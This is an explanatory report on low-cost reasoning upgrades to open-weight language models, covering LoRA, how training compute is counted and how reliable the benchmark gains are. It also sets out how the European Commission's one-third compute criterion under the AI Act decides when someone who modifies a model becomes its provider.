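# Cheap reasoning upgrades to open AI models and the rules for modified models

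## What is a reasoning upgrade, and how is its cost measured?

A reasoning upgrade is a short round of extra training that makes an existing language model work through problems in long written steps, and so solve more of them. Anyone can upgrade a model that its developer has published for download, and some upgrades cost very little. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of reproducing its best run at $9. Lawmakers therefore have to decide when the person who upgrades a model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret the European Union's AI Act as making this depend largely on how much computation the extra training took.

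### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, a developer runs text through the model in batches, often trillions of tokens in total. After each batch, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the tokens that followed and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. Most of a model's language ability, and most of the facts it can reproduce, come from this stage. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

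Some developers keep a model's trained parameters on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers cannot recall a model once they have published its parameters, and people can run it where nobody monitors its use and remove its safeguards more easily than those of a hosted model.

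Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller amount of data or feedback. It starts from the parameters that pretraining produced, so whoever does it benefits from the training the original developer paid for. Developers fine-tune their own models before release to make them follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it again. According to the same report, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

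### Two routes to longer reasoning

A model that answers a hard question immediately has only the computation behind a few tokens to work out the answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, each new token brings another pass through the whole network, and later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. Asking a model to think step by step helps somewhat, and a reasoning upgrade makes this behavior stronger and more reliable. The longer answers make the model more expensive to use, but this running cost is separate from the cost of training.

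The more direct route is supervised training on reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is a written step-by-step solution, often produced by a stronger model. The modifier collects problems, has the stronger model solve them, usually discards the solutions with wrong answers, and trains the weaker model to predict the remaining traces token by token, as in pretraining. The Chinese developer DeepSeek upgraded a family of smaller open-weight models this way in January 2025. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it used about 800,000 samples curated with its large reasoning model R1, and the student models had 1.5 billion parameters or more. DeepSeek reported that these students did better than small models it had tried to train directly by trial and error. In the view of Wang and colleagues, the method's weakness is that a student may pick up a shallow imitation of the teacher's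 style.

Trial and error is the other route, and its technical name is reinforcement learning. It needs problems with answers that a computer can check, such as a mathematics question with a numerical result or a programming task with test cases. It needs no worked solutions. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out a version that many low-cost projects have since copied. For each question the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case. A simple program gives each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and another for the right format. The algorithm then scores every attempt against its own group:

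score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, each correct attempt scores about +1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, while limiting how much one step can change the model. If all 16 attempts fail, they all get the same reward, so the correctness check gives the algorithm no basis for adjusting the parameters. The method can therefore only start from a model that already succeeds some of the time.

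DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's written solutions grew longer during training, although the reward depended only on correctness and format, and it began to check and revise its own work. But its solutions were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added a few thousand example solutions at the start and further rounds of both kinds of training. The two routes are easy to combine. The $9 run used reinforcement learning on a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces, so the price covers only the last of several modifications.

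### Adapters and LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, and most people lack access to the hardware this takes for a large model. The usual solution is an adapter, a small set of added parameters that the modifier trains while the original ones stay fixed. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced at Microsoft in *LoRA* (2021).

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, which multiply the signals passing through the network. Take one such matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces it with

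W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is small. The product BA is as large as W, so it can alter every entry, but only in a restricted pattern that the two thin matrices can express. (In practice a constant scales the product.) B starts out as all zeros, which means that the modified model is at first identical to the original and drifts away from it only as training proceeds.

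Full fine-tuning of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix adjusts 4,194,304 numbers. At rank 16, the matrices B and A have 32,768 entries each (2,048 × 16), so together they have 65,536, one sixty-fourth as many.

After training, the modifier can distribute B and A as a small separate file, which other people load on top of their own copy of the original model and can switch on or off. Or the modifier can compute W + BA once and publish the merged model, which has the same size and speed as the original. No one can tell from the merged model's shape that an adapter was used. With GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 on only some of the matrices. Storing the original and a hundred of these small files takes about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full adapted models would take 35 terabytes.

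For reasoning upgrades, LoRA mostly teaches a model as much as full fine-tuning does, despite the adapter's small size. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of reasoning traces, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. The company had expected the reinforcement learning result from a rough count of information. A right-or-wrong reward provides about one bit per attempt, so a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most some 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for a model of 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters to store them. LoRA did fall behind when the training set was too large for the adapter, and when the researchers attached it only to the model's attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had originally done.

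### Counting operations

The standard unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. There are two common ways to estimate how many FLOP a training run used.

One starts from the design of the model. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice that. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, added these up to 6, and the rule of thumb is

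training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives the same formula with several worked examples. In one, training a model with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.66 × 10^23 FLOP. If training goes through the same text twice, the tokens count twice. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of training runs, describes its method on a page called *Estimation*. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it counts only the active ones.

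The formula can undercount the computation in reasoning upgrades because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because their texts were short compared with twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. In a model 2,048 wide, the missing term is as large as the one they kept once a text reaches about 24,600 tokens. DeepSeek allowed attempts of 32,768 tokens and later twice that. The Commission's annex uses the number of parameters instead of the width in this condition. Practically every language model meets that version, so a modifier who relies on it could undercount the computation in a run on very long traces.

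Reinforcement learning takes additional compute because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. Generation uses only forward passes, so it adds roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token to the 6 used in training. Whether a total includes those 2 operations depends on who is counting and under which rule.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

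Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's A100. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP, or about 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP per chip-hour. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design when the details are available, since utilisation is often a guess. The Commission accepts either method if, in the provider's best judgement, the figure is accurate to within 30 percent.

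### What an adapter saves

LoRA trains one sixty-fourth of the numbers in the 2,048 by 2,048 example, and it would be natural to suppose that it needs one sixty-fourth of the computation. It needs about two thirds. Full fine-tuning does three jobs with each matrix for every token, and each job costs 2 operations per parameter:

1. Multiply the incoming signal by the matrix to get the output.
2. Pass the error signal back through the matrix, so that earlier layers can use it.
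3. Work out how each entry of the matrix should change.

LoRA still needs the first two, because the signal has to travel through the full original matrix in both directions. It skips the third because the original entries stay fixed, so it needs 4 operations per parameter instead of 6. The adapter's own arithmetic raises the total only slightly, to about 4.1 in the example, or 68 percent of the computation for full fine-tuning. This is in line with the "slightly more than ⅔" that Thinking Machines Lab derived. Hu and colleagues had measured a similar effect on GPT-3, where processing speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each chip, which cut training time by about a quarter.

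The saving in memory is larger. Training software normally stores several extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts, such as running averages of recent changes, but none for parameters that stay fixed. Using an adapter reduced the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Adapters therefore let people with modest hardware fine-tune a model and share the result easily, but under a rule that counts operations, the run is only about a third smaller than full fine-tuning on the same data.

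Reasoning upgrades take few FLOP because they use little data. Fully fine-tuning the Commission's 1.54-billion-parameter example model on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces would take about 9 × 10^16 FLOP, or ten minutes on one A100 at the utilisation assumed above. Pretraining the model took 1.8 million times as many FLOP.

Lawmakers have nonetheless had reasons to rely on training compute. It combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number, which the European Commission notes developers can estimate fairly easily. It also tracks performance when developers train models from scratch. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowered a model's prediction error by about 11 percent, and the trend held over many orders of magnitude. But those experiments measured how well models predict ordinary text as pretraining grows.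 A reasoning upgrade starts after pretraining, uses a different kind of data or feedback, and aims to improve problem solving. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but still applies it to these upgrades. Its indicative test for modifiers is whether they used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Because some modifications that make an open-weight model substantially more capable need so few operations, it is an open question whether any count of operations can identify them.

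## What have upgrades costing a few dollars achieved?

Several cheap reasoning upgrades have reportedly produced large gains on mathematics tests, but some of those gains shrink when researchers repeat the tests. The $9 run raised a small model's score on a hard competition from 23% to 43%, though each model was tested only once. Repeated tests of closely related models suggest a gain less than half that size. Gains from supervised training on reasoning traces have held up better. In early 2025 two groups used this method to raise a larger model's score on the same competition by more than 20 points, one of them with seven hours of chip time. Both relied on a stronger model to write the traces.

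### The $9 run

Wang and colleagues call their upgraded models Tina. Every Tina model starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason, so the measured gain comes on top of an earlier upgrade.

For the $9 version, Wang and colleagues added a rank-32 LoRA adapter and trained it by reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each question. The roughly 7,000 questions came from Open-RS, a project that had upgraded the same model with full fine-tuning. They used two Nvidia L40S chips, which they could rent for about $1 per chip-hour in April 2025. They saved a copy of the model every 50 steps, tested all 17 copies and picked the one with the best average score, from step 450 of 875. The $9 covers $8 for training up to that step and $1 for testing that one copy.

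The headline score comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The 2024 test set has 30 problems. The answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps and a program can mark them. The best copy solved 13 problems (43.33%), compared with 7 (23.33%) for the starting model.

Wang and colleagues also advertise a performance increase of more than 20%. This fits their average across six tests better than the 20-point gap between those two scores. The six tests are two years of AIME, three other sets of mathematical and quantitative problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. The best copy averaged 50.60, compared with 41.18 for the starting model and 41.60 for Open-RS2, the fully fine-tuned model trained on the same questions. The gain over either model is about 9 points, a relative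 increase of 22 to 23 percent. The advertised 260-fold cost reduction matches the ratio between $3,629 for DeepScaleR, the most expensive earlier project in their comparison, and $14 for a complete Tina training run.

### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on traces instead. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that follows instructions but does not specialize in long reasoning. They fine-tuned all of its parameters on 1,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

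They then raised the score to 56.7% without further training. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, their software replaced it with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work and correct a mistake. The benefit leveled off after about six replacements, and replacing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. This method uses extra computation every time someone runs the model, and the training cost does not include it.

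In *Sky-T1* (2025), the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, claimed that a model on the level of OpenAI's o1-preview could be trained for under $450. The team trained the same Qwen model on 17,000 traces. This took 19 hours on 8 H100 chips, according to the model card on *Sky T1 32B Preview*, a page from the model-hosting company DeepInfra. That is 152 chip-hours, so $450 implies a rate of just under $3 per chip-hour. At that rate, the s1 training run would have cost about $20.

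| | Tina ($9 version) | s1 | Sky-T1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Method | reinforcement learning with LoRA | supervised, all parameters | supervised, all parameters |
| Training data | about 7,000 questions | 1,000 traces | 17,000 traces |
| Chip time | about 8 hours (L40S) | 7 hours (H100) | 152 hours (H100) |
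| Training cost | $8 | about $20 | under $450 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 → 43.3 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 16.7 → 43.3 |
| MATH500 (500 competition problems) | 82.6 → 87.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 | 76.2 → 82.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 31.8 → 36.4 | 49.0 → 56.6 | 45.5 → 56.8 |

s1 and Sky-T1 start from the same model, but the two teams report different scores for it before the upgrade, ten points apart on AIME and nearly eight points apart on MATH500. Part of Sky-T1's larger gain on AIME therefore comes from a lower starting score. All three upgraded models remained far below DeepSeek's R1, which Muennighoff and colleagues list at 79.8% on AIME 2024.

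*LIMO* (2025) used even less data, training the same Qwen model on 817 examples. It reports scores of 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on a broader set of competition problems. Its explanation is that a pretrained model already has extensive mathematical knowledge, which a few hundred detailed solutions can bring out. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own result.

### Smaller adapters and larger models

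Tina and s1 each show that one recipe worked once. Thinking Machines Lab published a more systematic comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning in September 2025, searching for the best learning rate in each case. It ran its first reinforcement learning tests on a Llama model from Meta because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what a model learns later. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a larger and harder set of problems. Adapters matched full fine-tuning there too, including on AIME 2024 and 2025. In every case the model's solutions grew longer, and it began to backtrack and check its own work. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, has since published simple instructions for reproducing these results with its free training software.

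Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted to know whether reinforcement learning needs even the 3 million or so trainable numbers of a rank-1 adapter. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it stretches its input most. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on contain fixed random numbers. Training adjusts only the multipliers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many matrices in the network can share the same multipliers, so the whole network can have as few as one.

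With 13 multipliers, which fit in 26 bytes, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The gain could be 15 points or fewer than 4, because the paper reports two scores for the untrained model. The score is 76% in the text but 88.2% in the main results table, where 76.0% is the score of a smaller Qwen model.

On harder tests, which leave more room for improvement, the 13-parameter version rose from 64.6% to 74.6% (MATH500) and from 3.3% to 16.0% (AIME 2024) after training on 8,523 difficult problems. Its average over six mathematics tests rose from 40.3 to 50.1. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2, so training 13 parameters achieved about two thirds of the gain. Supervised training with so few parameters did much worse, reaching 83% on GSM8K.

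As with LoRA, producing a tiny file can still take a lot of computation. The GSM8K run took 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three times over). Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

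Both groups extrapolate to the largest open-weight models. Morris and colleagues found that bigger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 percent of full fine-tuning, and they expect models with a trillion parameters may need only a handful for many tasks. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could reproduce DeepSeek's run of 5.3 million attempts, which used a model far larger than any in the lab's own experiments. It estimates that training an adapter takes only slightly more hardware than running the model, while full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running it. An organization that can run a very large open-weight model can therefore probably train an adapter for it. The training would cost more than Tina's, though, because the cost of each token grows with the number of parameters the model uses.

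### What the price leaves out

Producing one copy of one Tina model costs $9 if the developer already knows at which step to stop training. Training that model for the whole run and testing every copy saved along the way costs $31. The five main Tina models together cost $275. Wang and colleagues reported a total of $526 for all their experiments in April 2025 and $798 in the 2026 version, which adds further experiments and repeated tests. Even $798 is low for research of this kind, because they took most of their settings from two earlier open projects and did little searching for better ones.

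The larger omission is the earlier training by Qwen's developers and DeepSeek, including the training of R1 itself. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested the model before and after DeepSeek modified it. Its average score over ten runs of AIME 2024 rose from 11.3% to 28.7%, so DeepSeek's upgrade had added about 17 points before the Tina project began.

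The 7 chip-hours of training for s1 also followed a longer process of preparing the data. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a trace for each. They dropped the badly formatted ones, had two Qwen models attempt the questions, and used a third company's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to grade the answers. Removing every question that either Qwen model could solve left 24,496, and they picked most of the final 1,000 from these, favoring long traces and a wide spread of subjects. The selection seems to have mattered, since training on a random 1,000 gave only 36.7% on AIME 2024. Training on the full set gave 53.3%, within the margin of error of the small set's score, but took 394 chip-hours, or well over $1,000 at Sky-T1's rate. Two cloud companies supported Sky-T1 with computing. None of these prices includes salaries.

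These omissions matter less to someone who wants to repeat an upgrade than to someone who wants to invent one. Muennighoff and colleagues have published their traces and code, so the next user can skip the collecting and filtering. Wang and colleagues have published the finished Tina models, which anyone can download for free.

### How far to trust the scores

A language model normally picks its tokens partly at random, so it can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next, which on AIME changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices. Scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points, most of all on small tests such as AIME. Changing the temperature, a setting for how freely the model picks less likely tokens, changed scores by up to 15 points, and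 running the same model on different computers changed them by up to 8. A small version of s1 scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME.

Averages over fewer runs can still mislead. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft reasoning model, warns that even two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 may disagree. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an off-the-shelf Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged between 42.9% and 47.5% on AIME 2024, depending on the seed, even with eight attempts per problem in each average. Those scores are about level with Tina's headline score, and the Qwen model is free and only slightly larger than Tina.

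Several details suggest that luck contributed to that headline result. The starting model's 23.33% was a poor run, since it averaged 29.00% when Wang and colleagues tested it ten times. The $9 version was one of 17 copies saved during the same training run. The copies saved 50 steps before and 50 steps after it scored 26.67% and 20.00%, and all 17 averaged 32.5%. Picking the best of 17 noisy results usually gives a number that is too high. LoRA's nine-point lead over full fine-tuning on the same questions also looks suspicious, because Thinking Machines Lab found the two methods about equal.

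Wang and colleagues retested one upgraded model, a Tina version trained on DeepScaleR's questions, with ten seeds. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 43.33% to 37.00%, which is still 8 points above the starting model and equal to DeepScaleR's score in the same check. Training it to that point cost about $17, based on the share of the run completed, against $3,629 for DeepScaleR. This is better evidence for cheap reinforcement learning than the $9 result, but it is still a peak score. Copies saved 500 steps earlier and later both scored about 30%, and after 2,500 steps the model scored 18.67%, well below where it started. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated testing changed the averages over all tests by only about 2 points, and they stand by their conclusions.

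Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the three Open-RS models but not Tina. One of the three, trained on the same questions as the $9 version of Tina, scored 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the starting model, with a spread of 5 to 8 points between runs. None of the three improved significantly, although the Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Of the many reinforcement learning upgrades of this starting model that they checked, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across the tests. Two others did better on AIME 2024 but gained little on the newer AIME 2025, which suggests that their developers had tuned them to the older test.

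Reinforcement learning improved models more when they had not yet been trained to reason at length. One such upgrade raised a small Qwen model's score on MATH500 from 51.7% to 73.5%, about the same as the 74.7% that Qwen's developers had achieved with ordinary instruction training.

Training on traces worked best in these re-runs. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025. After training on an improved set of 1,000 traces from the s1 project, it averaged 19.0% and 21.0%. Models of the same size trained on larger trace collections scored about 50% on AIME 2024 and 40% on AIME 2025. The s1 gains were smaller than those in the original report, which used a model more than four times as large, but they also appeared on the newer test.

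Testing one trained model many times doesn't show whether the same recipe would work again, because results also depend on the random seed used in training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes LoRA upgrades meant to make a 35-billion-parameter model reason in Greek. Accuracy differed more between training runs of the same recipe than between different recipes or datasets. Confirming the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training runs for each version, which a small project could afford at a few dollars per run.

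### Gains outside mathematics

It is less clear that cheap training on mathematics improves anything else. For Tina, the closest test is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The starting model scored 31.8% in one run. The 17 copies saved during the $9 training run averaged 35.2%, ranging from 30.3% to 40.9% with no visible trend as training went on. A single score on this test has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues left transfer to coding and other fields for later work. Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond mathematics to areas such as science or creative writing.

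The models trained on traces improved more broadly. Sky-T1 went from 40.8% to 56.8% on medium-difficulty coding problems and from 9.8% to 17.9% on hard ones, and both Sky-T1 and s1 gained 8 to 11 points on GPQA Diamond. But the s1 training questions included physics, chemistry and biology, so its gain does not show that practice in mathematics carried over to science. *LIMO* makes the strongest claim, that its model beat models trained on 100 times as much data by 40.5 points across a range of unfamiliar tasks. The re-runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues concentrated on mathematical reasoning, so they cannot confirm or refute this claim.

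## What does the EU AI Act ask of someone who modifies a model?

Under the European Commission's interpretation, most people who upgrade an open-weight model have no obligations under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. Those rules apply to a model's provider, but the Act does not define when a modified model becomes a new model with a new provider. The Commission filled this gap in July 2025 with its compute test.

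### From "new models" to one third

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, which is possible even for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Some models below this threshold also count, and some above it don't, such as a model that can only transcribe speech. The provider is the person or organization that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A private individual who lives outside the EU and gives the model away for free can be a provider.

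Only two passages in the EU AI Act deal with modified models. Both are recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its aims and guide its interpretation. According to recital 97, people may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself. Neither recital sets a minimum size for a modification.

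The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply to downstream modifiers, people who change a model without being its original provider or acting on that provider's behalf. In the Commission's view, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

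The criterion does not apply to companies that keep training their own models. The Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. DeepSeek is therefore the original provider when it trains its own models further, but a downstream modifier when it trains Qwen models on R1's traces. The distinction is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model that stays on the developer's servers. The Commission would look at who controls the weights, and the modifier clearly controls them when it has downloaded the model.

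If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model, and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold depends on whether the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The fixed threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for original models in this class and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for all others.

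Both fallback values are based on the lowest training compute in their class of model, so a modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute usually faces a lower limit. For example, a modifier who knows that a model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train can use up to 10^24 FLOP without meeting the criterion, but the limit is 30 times lower if they have no way of knowing.

On a separate FAQ page, the European Commission says more flatly that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. This answer omits the word "indicative" and the test of whether the model has changed significantly.

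For cheap reasoning upgrades, the difference in wording could determine whether the modifier counts as a provider. Under the guidelines, the Commission could still treat the modifier as one if the model had changed significantly, because the number is only an indication and the Commission reserves the right to assess each case. The FAQ's wording does not allow for this. In practice, a small modifier can probably rely on the FAQ, since the Commission alone enforces these rules and has told the public that most fine-tuning falls outside them. But the FAQ is no more binding than the guidelines, and it includes the same reminder that cases need individual assessment.

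### Why a third?

The Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, and it uses that expectation to justify each of the modifier's duties. The modifier must provide documentation because authorities and companies that build on the model may need to know how its properties have changed. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data, because a run this large will probably have used a lot of new data. If the original model had systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

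The Commission set a fraction instead of a fixed number so as to treat large and small models equally. Training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model. Under the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter and token, the number of parameters N cancels out:

6 × N × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × N × original tokens

new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens

Someone who fully fine-tunes a model on written text therefore meets the criterion when they use more than a third as many tokens as the original training did. This removes the effect of model size, as the Commission intended, but the result now depends on how much text the original developer used. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters, but one was trained on ten times as much text. The same modification takes the same amount of compute on both, but someone modifying the one trained on more text can use ten times as much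 compute before becoming its provider.

A larger weakness is that all these reasons concern large modifications. They explain why someone who uses a third of the original compute should have duties, but give no reason to think that a much smaller run leaves a model roughly unchanged. The Commission cites no experiments to support the one-third figure. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking", and it may change its approach as technology and the market develop.

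The Commission also relies on the *Blue Guide*, its handbook on EU product rules. Under it, a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". A reasoning upgrade aims to modify a model's performance, and the handbook's wording doesn't refer to how much effort the change took.

### The draft of April 2025

The Commission's first proposal was stricter in most cases. It appeared in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened on 22 April 2025. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

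| | Draft of April 2025 | Guidelines of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the number | presumption | indicative criterion |
| Original model without systemic risk | about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | a third of the original compute; if unknown, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Original model with systemic risk | about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | a third of the original compute; if unknown, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Original and modification together exceed 10^25 FLOP | modifier takes on systemic-risk duties | no separate rule for modifiers |

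Under the draft, anyone modifying a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train would have been presumed a provider if they used at least 0.3 percent of the original compute. The final criterion is about a hundred times higher, partly because the Commission raised the minimum in its definition of a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It did so because the models below 10^23 FLOP in its list of examples came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, and it did not consider them typical of what the Act should cover.

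The draft rule in the table's last row would have covered a gap that the final text leaves open. For example, a developer might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold, and someone else might then add 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. Under the draft, the modifier would have had to assess and reduce the resulting model's systemic risks if they knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office argued that otherwise nobody would have done so, because the original provider had no such duty. Under the final criterion, the modifier normally does not become a provider, because 2 × 10^24 is only 22 percent of the original compute.

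In the draft, the AI Office also said it assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. The Commission left that sentence out of the final guidelines.

### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who does become a provider has most of the same duties as the original one, but only for the part they added. The Commission applies recital 109 as follows:

| Duty | What the modifier must cover | Free and open-source release |
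|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, which the AI Office can request | the modification | exempt |
| Information for companies that build the model into their products | the modification | exempt |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | data used in the modification | still applies |
| Public summary of the training content | data used in the modification | still applies |
| Representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | appointment before release | exempt |

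The s1 project trained a Qwen model on traces from Gemini. If the developers of a much larger version crossed the threshold and released the result as open source, they would need a copyright policy and a public summary for their questions and traces, but would not have to account for the trillions of tokens that Qwen's developers had used. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), a study of how developers on Hugging Face have responded to the Act, describes the same two remaining duties for open-source models in general.

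The exemptions apply only if the license allows anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A license that limits use to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for access. The Commission's definition of charging includes offering the model only on a website with paid advertisements, or requiring users to hand over personal data for anything other than security. Optional paid support is allowed.

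Even if a modifier wants to give everything away, the modified model probably does not qualify as open source under the Act if the original developer's license limits the number of users and the modifier has to pass that limit on.

People who modify a model with systemic risk have many more duties if they become providers. The Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too, and the open-source exemptions no longer apply. These providers must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

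The AI Office stated in its draft that these duties would not be limited to the modification and that the modifier would have to do a new risk assessment. The final guidelines are less explicit, but they apply recital 109's limit only to documentation, copyright and the data summary. A modifier can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, for instance because its capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

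### Adapter files and in-house use

These duties apply only once someone places the modified model on the EU market. Uploading a merged model to a public repository fairly clearly counts, because the Commission lists such an upload as an example and treats the uploader as the provider, even when another company hosts the file. The main doubt is whether hobbyists and students are covered, because the Act only covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The Commission's example does not distinguish between commercial and private uploads, and the Commission leaves such cases to individual assessment.

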